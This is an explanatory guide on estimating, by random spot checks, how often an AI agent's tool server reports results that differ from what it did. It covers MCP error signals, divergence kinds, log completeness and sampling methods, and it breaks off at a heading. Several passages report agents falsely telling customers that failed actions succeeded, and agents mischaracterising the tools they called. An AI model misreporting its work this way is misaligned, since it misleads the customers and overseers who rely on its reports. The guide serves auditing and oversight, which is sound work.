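# Spot-checking an AI agent's tool server: estimating how often its reported results differ from what it did

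## Tool servers, their logs and the idea of a spot check

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as tools for looking up an order, changing a customer's address or paying an invoice. The agent sends each request to a tool server, a program that acts on another system, such as the order system or the bank, and returns a result. The result is usually the agent's only information about what happened, and it can be wrong. For example, a server may return "record updated" when the record has not changed.

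A spot check is a way to estimate how often a tool server's reported results differ from what it did. Someone picks past calls at random, looks in the affected system to see what each call changed, and compares that with the result the server returned. The number of mismatches in the sample puts a limit on how common mismatches can plausibly be among all the calls.

Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a common interface that replaces the separate integrations each application once needed for each system. The protocol's public registry held 23,569 entries in August 2026, according to a snapshot used to sample servers in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026).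 The details below are specific to MCP, but the statistics apply to any tool server whose calls are logged.

### The path of one call

Suppose a shop's agent has to refund a customer $20. The model picks the `issue_refund` tool from the list the server publishes and fills in the order number and the amount. The application that runs the model turns this into a short message in JSON-RPC, a text format for sending requests between programs. The message includes an ID number so the application can match the reply to the request.

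In some installations, the message passes through a gateway, a program between agent and server that logs every call and result and passes them on. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends gateways that log all tool calls to tamper-proof storage. It describes a regulated company that discovers, when its auditors ask for logs, that its MCP components never kept any. A gateway's log is better evidence than the agent's own account. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing the security of tool servers, relies on recorded protocol events because agents can omit, rename or mischaracterise the tools they called.

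The server now acts. For a refund it typically contacts a payment company, over a separate connection that does not run through the gateway. The payment company's system moves the $20, or fails to. The server then puts together a reply, which in MCP's format might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refund of $20.00 issued for order 1182." }
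    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The gateway logs the reply and passes it back to the agent. The agent reads the sentence about the refund and continues, perhaps by telling the customer that the money is on its way and closing the complaint. If no money moved, these later steps rest on a false premise, though each may look correct in the log.

### Where report and effect part

What the server says the call did is the reported result. What the call changed in the payment company's system is its effect. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a compact notation for the relation between them. They write a tool call as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action the agent requests, *r* the response it gets back, *S* the state of the world before the call and *S′* the state afterwards. They call a tool atomic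 if

*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

that is, if the response faithfully describes the change of state. Much research on agents assumes that this holds. In real systems it often fails, for reasons as ordinary as a connection that times out after the payment company has already acted, or an operation in several parts of which only some succeed.

In this notation, a gateway log contains *a* and *r* for every call. It doesn't contain *S* or *S′*, because those describe the payment company's system, which is on the far side of the server. Two calls with the same request and the same reply therefore leave matching entries even if one refund went through and the other did not.

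Stronger protection of the log does not change this. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a gateway that signs each entry with a cryptographic key kept from both the agent and the server. In tests, the software rejected all 200 receipts whose contents had been falsified after signing. But Maxwell explicitly excludes from the design's protection a malicious server that returns a success while misreporting its internal state. The same limit applies to a server with a bug, because the signature proves that the server sent the message but not that the message is true. Maxwell's main target is a different failure, in which the agent tells its user that an action succeeded although the tool returned an error or never ran. The log is enough to expose that, since it holds the result the agent misdescribed.

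The agent is no better a check than the log, because it reads only *r*, and a false success can be a perfectly well-formed sentence. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models and found that agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. Some of those wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, conflicted with something the agent could work out, but "Refund of $20.00 issued" offers no such clue. The agent could make a second call to look the refund up, and this may catch some faults, but if the lookup goes through the same server, the answer is just another reported result. A state check examines the affected system without relying on the server's report, for example by using the payment company's own records or directly querying the database that the server was supposed to change.

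Network engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1981) covers it under the end-to-end argument. According to lecture notes from Temple University, confirmation that a message reached the target machine is of little use, because the application needs confirmation that the target acted on it. A tool server's reply is closer to that than a delivery receipt is, but it still comes from an intermediary whenever the change happens in another system.

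### What MCP's success and error signals assert

*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the relevant part of the MCP specification, sets out two ways to report a failure. A protocol error replaces the result and carries a numerical code. It covers requests for a tool that does not exist, malformed requests and server errors. A tool execution error arrives inside an ordinary result, with `isError` set to `true` and an explanation in the text so that the model can read it and try again. It covers problems such as a date in the wrong format or a failure in an outside service.

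The word "success" therefore applies at more than one level. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, describes a tool error as a successful JSON-RPC result, meaning that the exchange of messages worked even though the tool failed. Similarly, the value `complete` in the reply above means that the server has finished answering and needs no further input, and it appears on failed calls as well as successful ones.

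That leaves `isError: false` as the actual mark of success, and it is weak evidence that the tool did what was asked. A server can omit the field, in which case the application assumes the call succeeded, according to Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult*. In the protocol's Python software kit, the field normally becomes `true` when the tool's code raises an exception, which interrupts a routine to signal that something went wrong. If the code instead returns the words "refund failed" as ordinary text, the kit marks the result as a success. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* warns programmers against this, but three of the 21 failures that Mehan provoked on live servers came back looking like successes, with the failure mentioned only in the text. If the code ignores a refusal from the payment company and returns its usual confirmation, neither the field nor the text shows the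 failure.

A tool call can also take effect even though the server reports an error. If the server's connection to the payment company times out, the server may return `isError: true` for a refund that the customer has received. An agent that trusts the error and retries will pay the refund twice. None of the results in Mehan's sample listed the changes that the failed call had left in place, and MCP has no standard field for them. Cancellation leaves the same uncertainty. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp types*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, defines a `cancelled` flag and notes that it confirms only the local cancellation. The remote work may have continued.

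Servers can also return structured data, such as a refund number, an amount and a time in separate fields, and the application can check these against a format that the server has declared in advance. A refund record can pass this test even if the refund never happened, because the test covers only the format. Adobe's *Return Value Requirements* goes further and says that users should be able to trust that a "success" result means the action really happened, and should get identifiers and timestamps to confirm it. This is a sensible requirement for people who write tools, and a refund number makes a state check much easier, but the requirement does not show how often a given server meets it.

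### An invented month of calls

In an invented example, a tool server handles in one month 40,000 logged calls that are meant to change something, with a total value of $2,000,000. These figures exclude calls that only read information.

| Kind of call | Number of calls | Typical value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 38,000 | $20 | $760,000 |
| Larger | 1,900 | $400 | $760,000 |
| High-value and irreversible | 100 | $4,800 | $480,000 |
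| All | 40,000 | | $2,000,000 |

The 100 high-value calls make up 0.25 percent of all calls but 24 percent of the money. Calls come in sessions of about ten, in which one agent works on one task, so a single fault can spoil several neighbouring calls.

Checking every call would show how often the server's reports differ from what it did, apart from mistakes in the checks, but it may cost too much. If a state check takes a person ten minutes, 40,000 of them take more than 6,600 hours, roughly the monthly work of forty people. Software can do many checks faster, but someone has to write it. Mansoor and colleagues point out that no program can infer from a call alone what a successful outcome looks like, so each kind of task needs its own test. Some effects are also in systems that the user can query only slowly or for a fee. Where an automatic check is cheap and reliable, the user should run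 it on every call instead of sampling.

Skipping checks takes no effort but leaves the rate of false reports unknown. A log with 40,000 reported successes looks the same whether none of them is false or 4,000 are. Customer complaints reveal some false reports, but a customer who receives an unexpected second refund may not complain, and nobody can tell from the complaints how many false reports were missed.

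Financial auditors take a course between these and check a sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies in the United States, justifies sampling when the cost and time of examining everything outweigh the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. Otherwise, the only alternative is to examine everything. In the invented month, the user checks 300 calls, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

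### The terms of a sample

The population is the full set of calls the user wants to draw a conclusion about, here the month's 40,000. A divergence is a call whose reported result does not match its effect, and the divergence rate is the share of calls in the population that diverge. If 200 of the 40,000 calls diverge, the rate is 0.5 percent. The rate has a definite value even if nobody has measured it, and the user takes a sample to estimate it.

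A random sample is a set of calls that a chance procedure, such as a computer's random number generator, picks from the population. In the simplest design, every call has the same chance of selection, which is about 1 in 133 for a sample of 300 calls out of 40,000. Random selection keeps human preference out of the choice. Someone who picks calls by hand may favour recent ones or ones that are easy to check, and these may go wrong more or less often than the rest.

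If all 300 sampled calls match, the divergence rate may still be above zero. If 40 calls in the population diverged (0.1 percent), about three in four random samples of 300 would miss all of them. If 2,000 diverged (5 percent), a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. The upper bound is the highest rate that is still compatible with a sample containing no divergences.

The user chooses a confidence level, which determines which rates count as compatible with the sample. At 95 percent, the user rules out any rate that would produce a sample this clean less than 5 percent of the time. For 300 clean checks, the upper bound is about 1 percent, or roughly 400 calls in the month. A user who wants 99 percent confidence from the same 300 checks gets a higher bound. The confidence level describes how the method performs over many samples. At 95 percent, the bound will fall below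 the true rate in no more than about one sample in twenty.

That remaining chance of error is part of what auditors call sampling risk, the chance that checking a sample leads to a different conclusion than applying the same check to every call. A sample can make a bad server look acceptable or a good server look bad. The PCAOB notes that this risk grows as the sample shrinks. But a larger sample does not fix a faulty check. If the person who checks refunds looks only at whether a refund record exists, and never at whether the money left the account, they will miss the same kind of divergence whether they check 300 calls or all 40,000.

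## What counts as a divergence, and what studies have found

To decide whether a logged call is a divergence, the person checking it has to know what the result means and which facts in the affected system would make it true. Mansoor and colleagues express such facts as a postcondition, a yes-or-no test on the state of the system after the call. For a tool that records an invoice, their test checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A test that checked only for the row would pass a half-written invoice.

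Their postcondition describes what the agent requested, whereas a spot check tests whether the server's report was true. If the server returns "refund refused: card expired" and no money moved, the request failed but the report is correct, so the call is not a divergence.

### Seven kinds of divergence

The table gives one invented call to the shop's tool server for each kind.

| Kind | Request | Reported result | Effect |
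|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Refund $20 on order 1182 | "Refund issued" | The payment company has no record of a refund |
| Partly done | Cancel order 1190 and refund it | "Order cancelled and refunded" | The order shows as cancelled, but no money moved |
| Wrong target | Change the address of customer 311 | "Address updated" | Customer 317, who has the same name, has the new address |
| Done twice | Pay invoice 77 | "Invoice paid" | The supplier received two payments |
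| Accepted but never completed | Refund $400 on order 1203 | "Refund queued" | Two weeks later, the refund is still in the queue |
| Unreported extra change | Change a customer's phone number | "Phone number updated" | The number changed, and the customer's opt-out from advertising disappeared |
| Error reported, change made | Refund $20 on order 1215 | "Error: payment service timed out" | The customer received $20 |

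A call that fits two kinds still counts as one divergence, because the divergence rate is a share of calls.

How to count a double payment depends on whether the server or the agent caused it. If the server sends the payment again after a slow reply, the log holds one call reporting one payment, and that call is a divergence. If the agent retries after a false error, the log holds two calls. The false error is the divergence, and the second call may correctly report a second payment. Some systems accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. This prevents the second payment but does not show what happened to the first. In the fault tests of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain unless the software also checked the target system.

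"Refund queued" may be literally true when the server returns it, but the shop relies on the refund eventually happening. The user therefore decides in advance how long each kind of change may take, say ten working days for a refund, and counts a divergence if the change has not happened by then. Checking too early produces false alarms. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents retry calls that time out, notes that a lookup can find nothing because the call failed, is still running, or has had an effect that is not yet visible.

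To count extra changes, the user needs a list of the fields that matter. Almost any update also alters a timestamp or adds a line to a history file, and counting those would make almost every update a divergence. Some evidence suggests that undisclosed changes occur in real servers. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them, and found mismatches in 9.93 percent. Some were undeclared changes of state, as when a file-search tool also alters the permissions of the folder it searches. However, most concerned what the tool could do, particularly descriptions that overstated it. Because the study compares descriptions with code, it does not show how often a call's result omits a change.

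### Cases that need a rule

Suppose a customer is owed $20, but the agent requests a refund of $200. The server refunds $200 and reports that it did. This is a costly mistake and the user should record it, but it is not a divergence, because the server's report is true. Counting it would mix the agent's errors into an estimate of the server's reliability.

A correct report can also look false if the data changes before someone checks it. If the server changes an address on Monday and the customer changes it again on Wednesday, a check on Friday finds an address that does not match Monday's result. This is not a divergence, because the report should be compared with the state immediately after the call. Finding that state usually requires a history of changes, which some systems do not keep.

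Vague results, such as "ok", an empty result or a bare success flag, are harder to classify. The sensible rule is to treat them as reports that the server carried out the whole request, once, on the right target. The agent takes "ok" to mean that the server did what it asked, and the user relies on the same reading. If "ok" were read literally, it would mean almost nothing and could hardly ever be wrong. Under this rule, a server that ignores one field of an address update has produced a divergence if it returns "ok", but not if it returns "updated, except postcode".

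Some calls can't be judged either way. Mansoor and colleagues let their automatic checks return "unknown" as well as true or false, and a spot check needs the same option. The user also has to decide beforehand how to count unknowns. The cautious choice is to treat them as divergences when calculating the upper bound, since leaving them out could hide the calls that went wrong.

### Severity classes, and why to fix them first

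Two divergences of the same kind can do very different amounts of harm. A server that saves an order note twice only adds clutter, but one that pays a $4,800 invoice twice may permanently lose the shop that money. The user therefore grades each divergence by its consequences, separately from its kind.

Three classes are enough for the invented month. A minor divergence is one staff can fix without loss to anyone, like the duplicate note. In a major one, the shop or a customer loses money or service that the shop can restore, like a missing $20 refund. A critical one is irreversible or involves more than $1,000. The class depends on the harm the divergence could do, so a duplicate refund is still major even if an honest customer returns it. The user may accept a few minor divergences but no critical ones, and may more often check calls that could produce critical ones.

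Before drawing the sample, the user should write down the kinds of divergence, the rules for hard cases and the severity classes. One judgement can change the conclusion, because at 95 percent confidence a single divergence among the 300 sampled calls raises the upper bound on the divergence rate from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Someone who has already seen a hard case and wants the server to pass can usually find a reason to call it a later overwrite, while someone who distrusts the server can stretch the rules to count it as a divergence.

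*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how commercial data services respond to altered queries. Seventeen apparent failures came from services that gave different answers when the researchers immediately repeated an unaltered query. The researchers reasonably excluded those services, and they disclose that they had to add this and other controls after seeing the results. A user whose job depends on the outcome would find it harder to make such choices fairly.

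People can still disagree when they apply written rules. Two members of Owotogbe and colleagues' team disagreed on 52 of 833 cases when they applied the team's finished scheme for classifying MCP faults. It therefore helps to have two people independently grade perhaps twenty calls from an earlier month, then reword the rules where their grades differ. The rules should then stay fixed until the sample is complete. If a sampled call fits none of them, the cautious choice is to count it as a divergence and add a rule for next time.

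### Silent failures in retrieved data

SilentProbe offers the most detailed evidence on how live APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another, can mislead an agent without returning an error. In one example, a query to a people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 records when it used the service's own term, `vp`. The same query with `vice_president` appeared to succeed but returned no records. A query with the company size in the wrong format also appeared to succeed, but it returned 160,884 records, the same number as a query with no size limit.

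Li and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison across 27 vendors. For each parameter, they sent a query without it, one with a valid value and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different date format. They counted a silent failure if the altered query returned nothing while the valid one returned records, or if it returned the same records as the query without the parameter. They scored 219 altered calls.

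The outcome depended on how the service had published its rules. When a parameter had a constraint that software could check, such as a list of permitted values, altered values returned an error in all 111 cases, excluding those the service still understood. When the constraint appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. The 111 errors are little evidence of how the vendors themselves behave, because 110 came from Monid, an intermediary that checked each query against the published rules and stopped invalid ones before they reached the vendor.

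The researchers also gave twelve models ordinary tasks that involved these services. In 94 runs, the final response contained no records. The models tried a different value in 11 of those runs, and none of those attempts recovered the data. The study's reported 12 percent detection rate for silent failures refers to these 11 runs. Many of the other answers included some caution, but 41 percent wrongly told the user that nothing matched, and 12 percent contained an invented figure.

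Kraishan found a much higher detection rate with planted faults. Agents treated plausible wrong values as a problem in 58.8 percent of trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. The two studies used different faults and different definitions of noticing, so neither study gives a general detection rate. At either study's rate, an agent would pass on many wrong results.

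SilentProbe tested only services that Monid offered, that cost no more than two cents a call, and it altered the queries on purpose, so its result of 44 in 61 cannot serve as a failure rate for ordinary traffic. It also discloses that its authors are affiliated with Monid. All the calls were read-only, so they had no intended effect to compare with a report. A server that drops an unrecognised field could do the same while updating a record, leaving the change partly completed, but SilentProbe did not test this.

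In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. An AI model first searched documentation and bug reports for likely problems with each tool. The researchers then wrote queries to test for these problems and confirmed the results by hand for 15 tools. They found 91 failures in 198 test cases, and traced 52 to the databases' own APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects those APIs to the agent.

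Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. For example, the API of ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, marks which submissions contribute to an overall classification, but the wrapper omits that field. The category closest to a divergence, poor error handling or false declarations of success, had four occurrences.

The 91 failures are 46 percent of the test cases, but like SilentProbe's figure, this is not a failure rate for ordinary calls. The researchers write that they picked the 15 tools because they had documented candidate failures. Elsewhere in the paper they call the selection random, but even a random choice of tools would not make the figure representative, because the test cases targeted suspected faults. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as representative. As in SilentProbe, the evidence mainly concerns incomplete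 data, which can mislead an agent badly but is a different problem from reporting a refund that never happened.

### Faults that developers have reported

Evidence from bug reports is more relevant to state-changing calls. Owotogbe and colleagues classified 833 GitHub discussions of faults in MCP servers. One of their categories, "Tool Result Propagation", includes servers that return success even though the underlying tool failed. In their survey of 55 MCP developers, 67 percent had encountered a fault in this category.

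The 67 percent may include developers who had seen only missing or badly structured results, because the category covers those as well as false successes. The figure also doesn't measure how often a typical call goes wrong, since a developer who met the fault once in a million calls would still answer yes. The sample of bug reports is similarly limited, because the researchers deliberately concentrated on the 200 projects with the most fault reports. They say that their counts do not estimate prevalence.

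In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) analysed 407 MCP-related bug reports and assigned them 419 labels. Their category "Tool Execution Logic" closely matches the first row of the table above, since it covers operations that the software logs as successful but that lack the intended effect. It contains five reports, about 1 percent of the labels. This low count is weak evidence that such faults are rare, because a crash is easy to notice, whereas a false success is reported only after someone notices that the change is missing.

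Their survey of 41 practitioners also supports grading severity separately from frequency. Two-thirds had encountered problems with the handling of tool responses, and 17 percent of the severity ratings for these problems were critical. Only 27 percent had encountered problems with making tools available to the agent, but 32 percent of those ratings were critical. The ratings are opinions about broad categories of fault, so a user still has to define severity by the consequences of a particular call.

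### Misreporting by the agent

An agent can also make a false claim when the server has reported correctly, such as writing "your refund is on its way" when the logged result is "refund refused". If the server logs "refund issued" but no money moved, the agent is repeating the server's error. The customer sees the same false message in both cases, but a spot check of the server counts only the second, where the logged result differs from what happened.

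Much of the published evidence on false success concerns agents. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose final database state shows whether the agent succeeded. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these they told the customer that they had completed the action. That is 36 percent of the failed runs, but about 6 percent of all runs.

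The share of false successes also depends on how unclear cases are counted. Advani labelled another 361 failures ambiguous because the agent's closing message both claimed success and admitted failure, or did neither. Counting all of them as false successes would raise the share from 36 to 56 percent of failures. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents recorded success in 1,425 (76 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed. That analysis included only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and only runs in which the agent had recorded a status.

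*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) finds the same behaviour in a very different task, producing three-dimensional objects with design software. Agents that made a single attempt declared the work finished in 153 of 156 cases, and 22 of the objects looked valid but failed at least one check of the requirements. When agents could measure the object before declaring it finished, the number of such objects fell to 5 of 156.

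These figures are a reason to check what agents tell customers, but they cannot be used to estimate a server's divergence rate. An agent may often misstate results that its server reported correctly, or it may accurately repeat a faulty server's false reports.

### No published rate for ordinary state-changing calls

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often ordinary state-changing calls on live tool servers diverge. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a list of 24,135, which avoids bias toward popular or suspicious ones. It found that 195 ran, and that none of their 2,766 tools seriously violated the required format for describing inputs. But it measured whether servers start and describe their tools properly, and a server can do both and still report refunds that never happened. Mehan called tools on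 live servers but deliberately avoided making changes.

In experiments that do examine changes, researchers usually plant the faults. Mansoor and colleagues used a simulated environment. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered tool responses in 120 scenarios, using 12 types of fault, to see how five agents coped. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which studies duplicate actions by agents, also compares behaviour under identical planted faults. Planting faults is a good way to compare agents or test a safeguard, but the experimenter decides how often the faults occur.

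The gap exists because outside researchers cannot responsibly issue thousands of refunds on other people's systems, and they rarely have access to the records that would show what happened. A company that runs an agent has the ordinary traffic and, in many cases, the right to inspect the affected systems. It has to sample its own calls to find out how often its server misreports results.

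## Listing the calls and drawing a random sample

A company that wants to sample its own calls first needs a list of them. It has to decide which calls belong on the list, test whether any are missing, and then draw the sample at random. Errors in the list deserve the most care because a larger sample doesn't correct them.

### Defining the population

The definition of a population specifies the server, its version, the tools and the period. For the invented month it might read "all calls from 1 to 31 October to version 4.2 of the shop's tool server that use a tool able to change something". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) asks for much the same details before anyone checks a claim about an agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Fixing these in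 advance stops anyone from narrowing the claim later to leave out an embarrassing case.

The version matters because an update can change the divergence rate. Suppose version 4.2 diverges in 0.1 percent of calls and is replaced mid-month by version 4.3, which diverges in 2 percent. With equal traffic, the rate for the month is about 1 percent, which describes neither version. A user deciding whether to trust the server after that month should define the population as the calls to version 4.3.

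The list leaves out calls that only read information. It includes calls that the server reported as errors, because some of them may have taken effect. Some requests have no reply in the log, so there is no reported result to check. The refund may still have gone through, so these calls should go on a separate list for someone to investigate.

The period has to end long enough ago for slow changes to finish, which means ten working days for a refund under the rule suggested earlier. It also has to be recent enough that the affected system still has its history. If the order system deletes its change history after 30 days, then by mid-November nobody can properly check an address change made on 1 October. In that case the user can draw part of the sample each week.

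According to the PCAOB standard, every item in a population should have a chance of being selected. If the user cannot check calls to one of the tools, the honest course is to exclude that tool from the population's definition and say so. If its calls were instead skipped when drawn, the conclusion would appear to cover them.

### Call, retry group or session

The user also has to decide what counts as one item. The call is the natural unit because the divergence rate is a share of calls, but the user could choose either of two larger units to answer questions that may matter more to the shop.

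A retry group is a set of calls an agent makes to do the same thing, such as three attempts to refund order 1182 within two minutes. If the user samples retry groups, they compare the last result the agent received with the combined effect of all the attempts. This shows how often the agent's last result is wrong, but it hides false errors that a later attempt corrected, which matter to anyone repairing the server.

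The month's calls also group into about 4,000 sessions of ten calls each. If 200 calls diverge and each is in a different session, then 0.5 percent of calls but 5 percent of sessions contain a divergence. If the same 200 calls fill 20 sessions, both rates are 0.5 percent. The shop may care more about the session rate, because one false result can spoil a whole task.

The unit drawn should match the unit in the conclusion. Drawing calls and then reporting the share of sessions that went wrong overrepresents long sessions, since a session of thirty calls has three times as many chances to be drawn as a session of ten. Drawing whole sessions and checking every call in them means the checker has to understand each task only once, but neighbouring calls tend to fail together, so 300 calls from whole sessions give a less precise estimate than 300 calls drawn separately. The rest of the example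 uses single calls.

### Is the log complete?

Gateways lose records of calls when the program restarts before saving them, when a disk fills up, or when a developer connects an agent directly to the server during an outage and forgets to change it back. The user can quickly catch the larger gaps by looking for hours with no calls, checking for jumps in the message IDs if the application numbers them consecutively, and comparing the log's monthly total of refunds with the payment company's statement. Matching totals are reassuring but can hide errors that cancel out, such as a $20 refund that was logged but never issued and another that was issued but never logged.

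Cryptographic protection such as a hash chain does not show whether a log is complete. Each entry in the chain contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, but an event that was never logged leaves it intact. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. A gateway log is also outside both the agent and the server, but it can contain only what passes through the gateway.

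Auditors know this problem well. The PCAOB standard warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal that an account is too low because items are missing from it. If a company shipped goods and never recorded the sale, no sample of recorded sales will include it. The auditor has to start from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents, and look for each shipment in the sales records. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor can examine payments the company made later.

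The same applies to a tool server. A state check of a logged call can reveal a second payment of invoice 77, because the checker looks up that invoice and finds two payments. But if a fault makes the server refund order 2001, which no agent asked about, no logged call would lead anyone to check that order.

### A second sample, from the affected system back to the log

The remedy is to draw a second random sample from the changes in the affected system. The user asks the payment company for a list of every refund and payment that the server's account made in October, draws some at random, and searches the gateway log for the call that requested each one. The user can check address changes and cancellations the same way, using the order system's change history.

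| Sample drawn from | Compared with | Can find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in the gateway log | The affected system | Reported changes that did not happen, or happened wrongly | Changes unconnected to any logged call |
| Changes in the affected system | The gateway log | Changes that no logged call requested | Reported changes that never happened |

Suppose the affected systems show 40,500 changes for the month and 500 of them have no call in the log. A sample of 300 drawn from the logged calls cannot contain any of those 500. A sample of 300 drawn from the changes would contain about four of them on average, and would miss all of them about one time in forty.

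A change without a matching call may not be the server's fault. Zhao gives an invented example in which a company's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email. The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the tool server a payment-company account that no employee or other program uses.

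Matching is easiest when the request includes an identifier, such as a refund number, that appears in both records. Without one, the user has to match on order number, amount and time, and two $20 refunds on the same order may be impossible to tell apart. The search should also extend a little beyond the month, since a change on 1 October may have resulted from a call on 30 September.

If software can do the matching reliably, the user should match every change and skip the second sample. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for a registry that controls which AI agents may contact each other. The monitor attaches an identifier to each request, goes through the requests and database changes in order, and raises an alarm if any request or change is still unmatched after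 a short wait. This catches requests that the registry dropped and changes that it fabricated or altered. The monitor has the advantage of being able to read both the traffic and the database, whereas a shop usually has only the export its payment company offers.

The user should report unmatched changes separately from the divergence rate, because the first is a share of changes and the second is a share of calls, so their sum has no clear meaning. A high share of unmatched changes also makes the divergence rate less reliable, because the list of calls left out part of what the server did. Neither sample can reveal an action that is missing from both records.

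### Three ways to draw

In a simple random sample, the user fixes the number of calls in advance and every possible set of that size has the same chance of selection. With a complete list this takes a few lines of code:

```python
import random

calls = sorted(open("october_call_ids.txt").read().split())
rng = random.Random("seed chosen after the list was final")
sample = rng.sample(calls, 300)
```

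Sorting the list and saving the seed (the random number generator's starting value) lets a colleague draw the same 300 calls with the same version of the program. The seed should be new each time, because anyone who knows that the user types `42` every month can work out which positions in the list the program will pick. The main drawback of this method is that the list has to be complete before the draw, so checking can't start until the period is over.

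Another method is to choose a random starting point and take every k-th call from there. If k is 133, this gives 300 or 301 of the 40,000 calls, evenly spread over the month. In the PCAOB standard's example of such a sample, an auditor examines every twentieth of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and multiplies by twenty to estimate $60,000 for the whole. The arithmetic is easy and the method needs no software.

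Sampling at a fixed interval fails when the traffic has a repeating pattern that lines up with the interval. Suppose every session has ten calls, and the tenth is always a refund that silently fails, so the true divergence rate is 10 percent. If the log lists sessions one after another and the user takes every 130th call, the sample always lands on the same position within a session. One starting point in ten gives an estimate of 100 percent, and the other nine give 0 percent. These estimates average to the correct rate, but no single one is close to it. An interval of 133, which is not a multiple of ten, would avoid this problem. Real traffic is less regular, but it does contain hourly jobs and nightly batches, and the user cannot tell from the sample alone whether the interval coincided with one.

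The user can also have software select each call independently, by generating a random number after each reply and choosing the call with a chance of, say, 0.75 percent. This doesn't require a finished list, so checking can begin while the history is still fresh. However, the sample size varies, which makes the workload harder to plan. For 40,000 calls, the average sample is 300, and about 95 percent of samples will have between 266 and 334 calls. This variation does not bias the estimated rate, provided the user calculates it with the number of calls actually drawn.

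Variation in sample size becomes a weakness when the population is small. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) compares the two methods for 100 items, 50 of them bad, at a sampling rate of 1 percent. A fixed-size draw picks one item, so it has a 50 percent chance of finding a bad one. Independent draws have a 39.5 percent chance, largely because more than a third of the time they select no items.

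A simple random sample is the best default for a month that is already over. Independent draws are suited to checking a server as it runs. There is little reason to take every k-th call, since a computer can draw at random just as quickly.

### Convenient calls and suspicious calls

A non-random sample can badly overestimate or underestimate the rate of divergence. Suppose that 200 of the 40,000 calls diverge, and that 150 of these are among the 4,000 calls that arrive at night, when a backup slows the payment connection. An employee who checks only calls that come in during office hours will find a rate of about 0.14 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and checking more of them will only increase confidence in the wrong figure. Choosing only calls whose replies include a refund number is a subtler mistake that also lowers the estimate, because a server that obtained a number from the payment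 company has probably completed the refund.

The PCAOB standard allows both random selection and haphazard selection, in which an auditor picks items without any deliberate pattern. A user checking a tool server should use random selection, because the upper bound depends on knowing each call's chance of being selected, and that chance is unknown when a person picks calls haphazardly.

Choosing suspicious calls to check leads to the opposite error. If the shop investigates 400 calls that customers complained about or that an agent seemed unsure of, and finds 60 divergences, the rate among them is 15 percent. That rate is a poor guide to the other 39,600 calls, for the same reason that tests aimed at suspected faults cannot show how often ordinary calls fail.

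Those 400 calls are still worth checking, and auditors have a way to combine them with a sample. Under the PCAOB standard, items the auditor decides to examine in full are not part of the population for sampling. The auditor projects the sample's result onto the remaining items only, then adds the errors found in the items examined in full. If the shop draws 300 of the remaining 39,600 calls and finds one divergence, the projection is 132 divergences. Adding the 60 found in the 400 calls gives 192, or 0.48 percent of the month's calls. The projection is unbiased but very uncertain, because it is based on a single divergence.

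A random sample can also become a convenience sample after the draw. If the checker cannot find the record for a sampled refund and replaces it with the next call on the list, the sample loses the kind of call most likely to have gone wrong. The checker should keep the original call in the sample and count it as unknown. For the same reason, the checker should not discard a draw because it contains "too many" refunds or seems to bunch around one weekend, which random samples often do.

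### Selecting after the server has replied

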